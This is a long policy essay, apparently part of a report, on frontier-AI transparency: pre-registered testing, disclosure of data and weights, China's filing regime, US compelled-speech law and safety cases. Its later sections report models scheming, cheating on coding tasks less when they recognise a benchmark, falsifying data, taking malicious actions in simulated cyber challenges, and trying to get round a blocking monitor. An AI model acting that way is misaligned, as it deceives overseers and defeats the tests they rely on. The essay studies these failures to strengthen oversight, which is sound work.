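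AI has no equivalent list, so nobody can make the same calculation for system cards. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tested several versions of a model to do well on general benchmarks, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They say similar practices could spread to safety tests. Companies can also stay silent about failures. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023.

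Readers who rely on a card's summary could easily miss an unfavourable result that appears elsewhere in the card. Norwegian researchers at Simula describe a UK government test, reported in Anthropic's earlier card, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. They objected that Anthropic had placed this and other declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline.

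### Registering tests in advance

Registering AI tests in advance, as Guha and colleagues propose, would give outsiders a list like the FDA's. A regulator or another independent body would hold the dated plan, which should specify the tests, the model version, the number of trials, the danger threshold and the rules for excluding results. The developer then couldn't quietly raise the danger threshold from 60% to 65% after its model scored 61%.

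Registration should still allow changes. Testers may discover during testing that their instructions confuse the model, or that an unexpected ability deserves a new test. They could make changes as long as they recorded them and reported the original results too. Tests added later would still be useful, but readers would know the developer had chosen them after seeing some of the evidence.

The weakness of registering a test plan is that an AI company can run the test privately, look at the score and only then register the plan. Secret trials are harder to run in medicine because they need patients and doctors, whereas one employee may be able to run an AI benchmark in an afternoon. Registration would therefore work much better if an outside checker could inspect the company's testing logs. Even without inspections, a developer could not change the plan unnoticed after registering it, and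 anyone who hid earlier tests would have to do so deliberately.

### Details that are dangerous to print

Some details that would help a reader judge a test would also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues cite instructions for acquiring a weapon, completing a critical step in an attack, or working with a pathogen whose details are not widely known. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada adds that publishing successful jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, could show people how to misuse the model.

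Developers can often redact the dangerous details of a test question and still publish a useful example. A sample question in STREAM hides the name of the pathogen and the trait that an attacker would enhance, but still shows that the model had to choose genetic targets, describe each laboratory step and explain how to verify the result. STREAM also suggests stating how difficult the sample is compared with the rest of the test, so that readers don't mistake an unusually easy question for a typical one.

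The imagined company could tell the public how many attempts the red team made for the two successful attacks, how long each success took, and whether the company had fixed the weaknesses. It could give a government testing institute the exact wording of the attacks and the model's answers. Under STREAM, a developer that omits sensitive details loses no credit if it gives them to an independent body and that body provides a statement for the report. Readers get an expert's judgement if the body states that it checked the questions and found them relevant to the threat, but they learn very little if it states only that it received them.

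Publishing scores can also create a risk, because they may draw attackers' attention to a capable model or a promising method. This is rarely a good reason to hide the score of a model that anyone can use, since attackers can try it themselves. Developers have a stronger reason to delay a report if it would reveal a specific weakness that they can fix within a few weeks.

Harmless questions may also need to be kept private, because a later model could train on published questions and score well without having the ability they measure. Some testers add a distinctive string of text to a test to detect copies in training data, but this doesn't reliably keep the questions out. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding a large share of the questions and suggests that impartial outsiders hold them. Private questions are harder for readers to assess, but Reed and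 colleagues point out that publishing even one example gives outsiders valuable information while keeping most of the benefit of a private test.

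## Disclosing algorithms, training data and model weights

A system card mostly describes how a model behaves. Some laws also require companies to disclose what went into a model, and critics sometimes want technology companies to "publish the algorithm". For a neural network, the kind of program behind every frontier model, that could mean publishing any of at least six things.

### What "the algorithm" could mean

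In older software, an algorithm is a set of rules that a programmer wrote. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives the example of the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to the company's official filing, Weibo scores each topic by adding three measures of its popularity and multiplying the total by a rate of interaction. Someone with the exact formula and its inputs could work out why one topic ranked above another.

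A language model has no such formula, because its behaviour comes from the weights that training produces.

| What a company could publish | What outsiders could learn about safety | What a rival or attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (how the parts of the network fit together) | Very little, because models with the same architecture can behave very differently | Design ideas |
| Training code | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | Methods that were expensive to develop |
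| Training data | Whether the data included dangerous material, private records or the answers to safety tests | A valuable collection to copy, with any dangerous documents in one place |
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation) | Which behaviour the developer requested in this product | Hints about how to get round the instructions |
| Behavioural specification (a description of how the model should behave) | A standard to compare with the model's real behaviour | Very little |
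| Weights | Whatever tests can reveal, including what the model does without safeguards | The model itself |

The behavioural specification is the easiest item to publish, and it gives users a standard to judge the model against. If a company states that its model should never help anyone enhance a virus, a user who gets such help has found a clear failure. But the specification describes what the developer wants, so it isn't evidence that the model complies. A system prompt is closer to the working product, but a company can rewrite it in minutes, so a dated history of changes is more useful than a single copy.

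Training data can help testers choose which tests to run. If the company with the virology model removed papers on enhancing viruses before training, it took a real precaution. If it left them in, testers should check what the model learned from them. In either case, the training data alone can't establish what the model can do. A model trained without the papers may piece together the missing knowledge from other documents, and one trained on them may not have learned much from them.

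The weights contain the most information, but nobody can yet read them reliably, so an outsider would learn mainly by running tests, which takes expensive hardware. The weights also don't include the filters and monitoring around a commercial product, so they are better evidence of what a thief could do with the model than of how safe the product is. If the model is dangerous without these safeguards, publishing the weights creates the risk that outsiders wanted to assess.

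### What Chinese companies file

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file information about their algorithms. The first rules covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos that people see. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch.

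The CAC published the first 30 filings that August. Most were a single page with six short answers, and Sheehan and Du found them so general that an outsider could have guessed much of the content. The government received more information than the public did, according to the registry's user manual. Companies had to name each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload an assessment of the algorithm's security. They apparently did not have to submit any code.

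It's unclear how much officials could do with this information. Sheehan and Du cite an account of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry was a useful start, because officials learned from it what they didn't know and what to ask for next.

Rules for generative AI followed in 2023, and the CAC added a much more demanding procedure for services open to the public. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous analyst who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, lists five documents that a company submits:

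- a report on its own security assessment;
- its service agreement with users;
- its rules for the people who label training data;
- its list of blocked keywords;
- its test questions.

The company also creates accounts that let officials test the model before launch. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

Scholars disagree about whether this registration amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers saying that many companies merely register their assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better, since officials can keep a service offline. But those accounts sometimes conflicted, and the procedure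 was already changing quickly at the time.

According to an official notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing by October 31, 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 applications running on models that had already been filed had completed a simpler local registration. Companies clearly can complete the process in large numbers, but nobody outside the government can calculate a pass rate because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The CAC may take down public services that haven't filed, and app stores must check compliance before listing a service, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

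### China's numerical tests

The tests behind these filings come from a standards committee, TC260. In February 2024 it issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that named more than 30 risks and was meant to inform a national standard. That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

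The standard lists 31 risks and sets out how to test for them. The table gives its main thresholds.

| What the test checks | Smallest allowed question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
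| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data is free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% for the human check and 98% for software |

A company must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of the content in a sample is illegal or unhealthy. It needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords to help detect bad content, and should update it every week.

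These rules are clearer than anything in California's SB 53, and a regulator can repeat the tests. But the 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. Seventeen of the risks must have at least 50 questions each, so if a bank contains 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 on each of three risks and still pass with 92.5%. A 10% failure rate would also be far too high for catastrophic misuse, since it would allow 10,000 harmful answers to 100,000 dangerous requests.

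The standard's first group of risks concerns "socialist core values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Other groups concern discrimination, copyright, privacy and unreliable answers. No item specifically covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Broad items on national security and illegal content might cover some cases, but the imagined virology model could still pass without anyone asking it about virology.

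The public sees very little of this evidence. The standard requires a chatbot's provider to tell users the service's intended uses and limitations and to summarize the models and algorithms it relies on. The CAC requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Neither rule requires a company to publish its test scores, so Chinese citizens mostly learn that a service has passed. Chinese officials can see a company's test questions and try the model before launch, which California's SB 53 doesn't provide for.

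### Training-data summaries in Europe and California

The EU also gives officials more information than the public. According to the AI Act's introductory text, the public summary of training content should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, for instance by listing the main data collections. The technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, would be more useful to a safety expert. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered the data.

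A right to request documents achieves little if officials don't use it. *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024) argues that lobbying by technology companies and member states left the Act too reliant on self-regulation, with weak oversight and investigation. The model reports that companies send under the Code of Practice partly make up for this weakness for the most capable models.

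California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems of any size that are available to Californians and requires a "high-level summary" on twelve topics. The topics, listed in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

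Two of the topics could help a safety researcher. The developer must state whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, which might reveal that it removed dangerous biology papers. It must also say when it collected the data. If collection ended before a test's questions appeared online, the model probably didn't learn the answers from that dataset, but a high score is more suspect if collection ended later.

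Most of the other topics are more useful for copyright and privacy, though the summaries are limited there too. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) imagines an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might give her a source and a range of dates to investigate, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

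Outsiders also struggle to check whether a data disclosure is complete. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used to train its AI. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others. The judge could question Meta's lawyers at a hearing, but an ordinary reader of a summary cannot. Sometimes the information comes out without the developer disclosing it. Benesch's *AI Reporter August 2026* (2026) cites reports that hacked source code from Suno, an AI music company, identified YouTube Music and Deezer among its training data sources.

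### Trade secrets and theft

Companies object that disclosure gives their work to competitors. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) reports. The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI based this part of its case on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

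The objection is reasonable for a complete list of sources or their exact proportions, but much weaker for a high-level summary. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI also doubted that its trade secrets would be of any value to consumers. That may seem inconsistent with the claim that they are very valuable, but a rival's engineers can use details that mean nothing to most customers. The same is true of a regulator's engineers. xAI's argument is therefore a better reason to show the details to experts in confidence than to keep them from everyone.

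For model weights, security is a stronger objection to disclosure than commercial secrecy. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards, as anyone can with a downloadable model. CSIS found that nearly all the frontier AI frameworks it examined require developers to protect weights, so requiring publication would contradict most existing policy. Even a confidential copy in a government office would add another place from which someone could steal the weights. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request code, data and weights, so it would need to address this risk.

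Some smaller items, such as China's keyword lists, also help attackers. An official can use such a list to check a filter for obvious gaps, but a user who has it knows which words to avoid. Publication can also improve security, because outside researchers may find a gap before a criminal does. This is a reason to let vetted researchers examine safeguards.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Lawfare, a legal publication, includes SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that could face such a challenge. The outcome depends largely on which of three standards a court applies:

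- **Zauderer**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. A state can require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not too burdensome.
- **Central Hudson** is stricter. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny** is the hardest to satisfy. The law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

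In xAI's case, Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied the Central Hudson test and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. He left open whether a fuller record might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's position, argues for relaxed review of laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

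Nine days before that hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate disclosure laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But it found that two other duties probably violated the First Amendment. One was to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, which a company often has to estimate. The other was to assess the company's financial risks from climate change, which the court considered a subjective prediction about a politically contested topic.

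If courts apply this reasoning to frontier AI, a state could more easily compel the virology company to publish its score of 61% than its opinion that the model is safe. A test score resembles a company's own emissions figure because it records something the company measured, while a judgement that the remaining risk of catastrophe is acceptable looks more like the climate-risk assessment. SB 53 clearly requires a summary of the company's risk assessments but may not require the score, so its drafters may have chosen the requirement that is harder to defend in court.

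The comparison isn't exact, because a developer's assessment of its own model is more closely connected to a sale than a forecast of how climate legislation might affect a business is. The law firm Akerman loosely compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, because it requires transparency without telling developers what their models should output. The climate decision was also preliminary and doesn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

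One part of the ruling could encourage heavier regulation. The court noted that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly instead of making companies write about them. By the same logic, a state that loses a case over AI disclosure might require specific safeguards instead, and developers would lose the freedom to choose their own.

### Who should see what

Tiered disclosure addresses many of these objections by giving each audience only the detail it can use safely. Redaction with a stated reason, which SB 53 already allows, works well for documents such as a system prompt. For weights and large datasets, it is better to have an inspector examine them in a secure setting, working on the company's own machines and taking away only the findings.

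To check whether the virology company removed papers on enhancing viruses from its training data, a regulator could send a virologist to search the data for 200 such papers and count the matches. The data would stay private, but the public could learn that the search found, say, three of the 200. The virologist would also need to check training records, since the company could otherwise present a cleaned copy of the data that it never trained on.

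The following division seems sensible for a frontier model whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | Technical description | Full details where a claim depends on them |
| Training code | Summary of the training methods | Detailed description of the methods | Inspection on the company's machines |
| Training data | Main sources, collection dates, and what the developer filtered out and why | Detailed list of sources and filtering rules | Searches and samples on the company's machines |
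| System prompt | Text and dated changes, with reasons for any redactions | Full text | Full text and internal records of changes |
| Behavioural specification | Full text | Full text, including versions for internal models | Records of how the developer trained and tested the model against it |
| Weights | A digital fingerprint | The fingerprint and security plans, but no copy | Supervised use of the model, with deeper access for tests that need it |

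The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code. If the company published a fingerprint with its test results, an auditor could later confirm that the released product used the tested weights. This would settle doubts like those about which version of Mythos 5.1 produced which score.

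When material is confidential, the public should at least learn what officials examined, when they examined it and what they concluded. China's list of approved services, by contrast, gives a chatbot's filing number but doesn't show which tests the chatbot nearly failed or how many times the company had to change it.

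## Whether test results support a claim of safety

A regulator could read all of a developer's test results and still not know whether the model is safe to release, because the results only show what the model did in a limited number of trials. A claim of safety is about what the model will do after release, when millions of people may use it in ways that nobody tested.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks into steps the inference that developers usually make from test results to a claim of safety. A developer works out how its model could cause harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the dangerous ones. It then tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes precautions, such as delaying the release. If the model fails, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

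A model that fails a proxy task may still be able to do the dangerous task it stands in for. It may have failed because the testers gave it poor instructions, because a safeguard blocked its answer, or because it deliberately held back. Even a model that cannot do the proxy task might manage the dangerous one in some other way.

### A small safety case

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning so that other people can look for flaws in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 and that many other industries have followed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which the developer supports each claim with evidence and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. A system card can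 contain plenty of claims and evidence without any argument to connect them.

The imagined virology company has to argue that its safeguards keep the model's knowledge from the wrong people. The model outscored the experts, so the company cannot argue that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. The company's main claim might be that, with safeguards on, the model gives people without biology training no meaningful help with a biological attack. It could support this claim with five subclaims.

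| Subclaim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the main ways an attacker could use the model | An analysis by biosecurity experts | The experts missed one |
| In ordinary use, the model doesn't make novices better at the relevant laboratory work | A trial with 60 novices on a harmless task | The trial was too small, or the harmless task was a poor substitute |
| Attackers rarely get past the safeguards | A month of red-teaming with two successes, both since fixed | Real attackers are more numerous and share their methods |
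| Nobody can use the model without the safeguards | Security tests and checks on staff | A thief or an employee finds a way |
| The public gets the version that the company tested | A digital fingerprint and records of the settings | The company updates the model later |

The company needs all five to be true. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

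A small trial that finds no significant effect is poor evidence that the effect is small. Suppose 30 novices attempt a task using the model and 30 attempt it using only a search engine, and three people in the first group succeed compared with two in the second. The developer could truthfully report no significant difference, but at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with the model raising the success rate by almost 20 percentage points.

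The subclaim about attackers is probably the weakest. Suppose the red team's ten members spent another month testing after the company fixed the two weaknesses, and they found no new one. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, ten person-months without a success give an upper bound of about 0.3 successes per person-month. If 100 equally skilled attackers each spent a month on the released model, they could succeed up to about 30 times, and one of them could post the method online. The company would need another subclaim, for example that its monitoring would catch an attacker before the model's answers added up to meaningful help.

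"Meaningful" also needs a definition. If the company defined it as raising a novice's chance of success by more than five percentage points, a reviewer could see that a trial with 60 people is too small to support the claim. The claim must also name the product it covers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a safety case that relied on Fable's safeguards would not cover Mythos.

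### Assumptions that developers should declare

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that safety claims based on evaluations depend on assumptions that developers rarely justify. Three of them apply to any model that already exists:

- **Full threat modelling:** the developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm.
- **Valid proxy tasks:** a model that fails the proxy task could not succeed at the dangerous one.
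- **Adequate elicitation:** the testers drew out the model's full ability.

A proxy can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. If a model cannot explain why a routine laboratory procedure failed, it probably can't guide a novice through a harder one. But a low score on questions about growing a virus proves little if an attacker could order the virus by having the model write a convincing letter to a careless supplier.

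All three assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a model acting by itself. Misuse is limited by what human attackers can do, and testers can have better tools than attackers. The developer can give its testers a version that doesn't refuse and let them train it further, while the public can reach the model only through a monitored service. If the testers still fail, most attackers probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to justify the assumptions for autonomous models, which might deliberately do badly on a test or notice routes to harm that people overlook.

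Outside testers often lack these advantages. When they ran benchmarks on Claude Fable 5, its safeguards flagged some harmless prompts. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's own apps then switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer them, and recorded the switch only in a separate log. In the interface that most evaluators used, flagged prompts produced refusals, so a tester who counted refusals as failures would have underestimated Fable.

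Developers also use tests of current models to make claims about future ones. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and assume the gap will be long enough for them to notice the precursors first. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can reliably predict the size of this gap, or even whether it exists. Both kinds of ability might appear together in a single large training run.

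Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For high-risk systems, development would stop unless the experts judged the assumptions very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart think some of the assumptions about autonomous models cannot currently be justified, so this rule would probably halt much frontier development immediately. A legislature that didn't want to halt development could still require developers to publish their assumptions. This would be a small burden on developers, and it resembles the EU Code's requirement that they state when their reasoning would no longer hold.

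### How a published safety case held up

Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This lets outsiders scrutinize the argument. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

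Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the abilities needed for scheming. For each result, they asked how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found "moderate" support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in real use, where a model may have tools, a long memory and far more attempts than in the tests.

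The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. In each case, a single change passed through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it. The CrowdStrike example is persuasive, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a dangerous change, but not how often a saboteur would succeed.

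The reviewers had to choose their own threshold because DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini or had written it purely as research. They still praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case, because they could not have found its flaws otherwise.

Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the model was unsafe, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She criticizes safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. If the virology company asked its staff to defend the safeguards, they would probably report that they had fixed both weaknesses. Staff asked to find fault with the safeguards might ask whether both attacks exploited a deeper flaw that was still there. A regulator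 could require developers to submit the best argument against release alongside the argument for it.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI often begin when the model is nearly finished and rely heavily on its test results. By contrast, engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the design decisions that made a crash unlikely as well as by its test results, and they keep updating the safety case until the aircraft retires. Feakins and colleagues warn that the approach used for AI could lead to "paper safety", in which the safety case confirms a decision the company has already made.

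The outline by Feakins and colleagues covers biological and similar weapons as well as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they call for controls during development, at release and afterwards. The virology company could include its decision to filter the training data. This improves on a case built only from final tests, but somebody still has to show that the controls work. They cite a training method that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but researchers measured that reduction by testing how models behaved.

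Traditional safety cases also assume that engineers specified the system in advance, but Lee and colleagues point out that this is not true of AI models. Companies that build products on someone else's model may not control when it changes. Lee and colleagues therefore offer templates for safety cases that developers update as new results arrive. They demonstrate the approach on a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it remains untested on risks like a biological attack.

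### Hidden objectives

Testers can imitate an attacker, but they have no equivalent way to check whether a model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues while concealing it from its developers. Sabotage during a test is important evidence of such a goal, but good behavior does not rule one out. A model with a hidden objective may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and its answers would then look the same as those of a model without one.

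A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is:

0.05*q* / (0.05*q* + 0.95)

If the test catches 80% of models with such an objective, *q* is 0.2, and a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 5% to about 1%. If such a model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, *q* rises to 0.6 and the probability falls only to about 3%. If it always recognises the test, the probability stays at 5%, however many trials the company runs.

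A model that passes a test can also fail in a slightly different situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra never tried to get round a second AI model that had blocked one of its actions, whereas its predecessor tried in 5% of trials. OpenAI cautioned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every restriction elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute then gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which it seemed to have internet access. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 trials. It still did so in two of 500 trials when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

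The institute had simulated everything, so no real software was at risk. But the result shows why a developer should report a zero as the result of one test. Incidents outside planned tests can also change a developer's estimate of risk. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report.

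### Models that recognise tests

Several measurements from 2026 suggest that test awareness is common and growing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, roughly the chance that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

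Part of the models' skill at telling test transcripts from real ones may come from obvious differences between the two sets. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, many of them short questions, compared with just over half of the real ones. The study also measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

Researchers can see what a model brings up unprompted by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and because Astra so often mentioned being tested, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's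 alignment in either direction.

These figures are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models for signs of test awareness. It found that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

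cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure doesn't show how the choices changed. The awareness might have made the model behave better, worse or just differently, and a reader needs to know which before deciding how far to discount the good results. Of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that test awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects", even though the model's internals could largely tell tests from real use.

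The effect may be larger in newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a coding task, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a developer whose test was equally obvious to the model would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

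Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether the UK institute's challenges were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous than a model that attacks real targets. However, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated and then gone beyond their instructions.

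Developers have some ways to reduce the problem. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models. Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models that had originally done the work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either Astra or its predecessor mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real, though it can't rule out awareness that neither model expressed.

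A developer can also suppress the model's internal signals of test awareness and see whether it behaves differently, since research cited by Li and colleagues found that changing these signals alters safety-relevant behaviour. Withholding the result is the least useful response. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to report full results from a test of extreme misbehaviour because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic was open about its reason, but readers would have learned more from the full results with a warning about test awareness.

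### The audit gap

Laws that rely on behavioural tests may provide less assurance than they are meant to if those tests cannot rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) support this argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* with an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They define the audit gap as the difference between the model access that the evidence for one of these instruments requires and the access that independent checkers have.

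They call assurance fragile if outsiders cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. The claim can still be true. The virology company may have excellent safeguards, but if only its own staff can test them, outsiders have little reason to be sure.

Seth and Sankarapu rate an instrument green if checkers already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if the instrument needs access that checkers don't have at scale. Four of their ratings show that they applied this rule unevenly.

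| Instrument | Access its evidence presupposes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Testing and documents | Red |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Testing and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Testing only | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify framework | Testing only | Green and amber |

SB 53 and Article 55 presuppose the same access but have different ratings. Eight instruments that presuppose only testing are rated amber, but the rule would make them green because checkers can already test models. This seems to be because Seth and Sankarapu sometimes rated how hard a safety claim is to prove instead of the access that the accepted evidence requires. Elsewhere they place SB 53 among laws that need evidence from a model's internals. On that reading, Article 55 should probably be red as well, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks.

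Seth and Sankarapu also make smaller errors. They refer to four red rows, but their table has three. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They write that SB 53, one of those four, has no civil penalties, but it allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The ratings also overstate what SB 53 demands, because it doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu partly concede this, noting that many of these instruments may deliberately ask for a sound process because nobody can fully verify the outcome. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which laws are weakest. The underlying argument still holds, because it depends on the limits of behavioural tests and not on the ratings.

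### Evidence from inside the model

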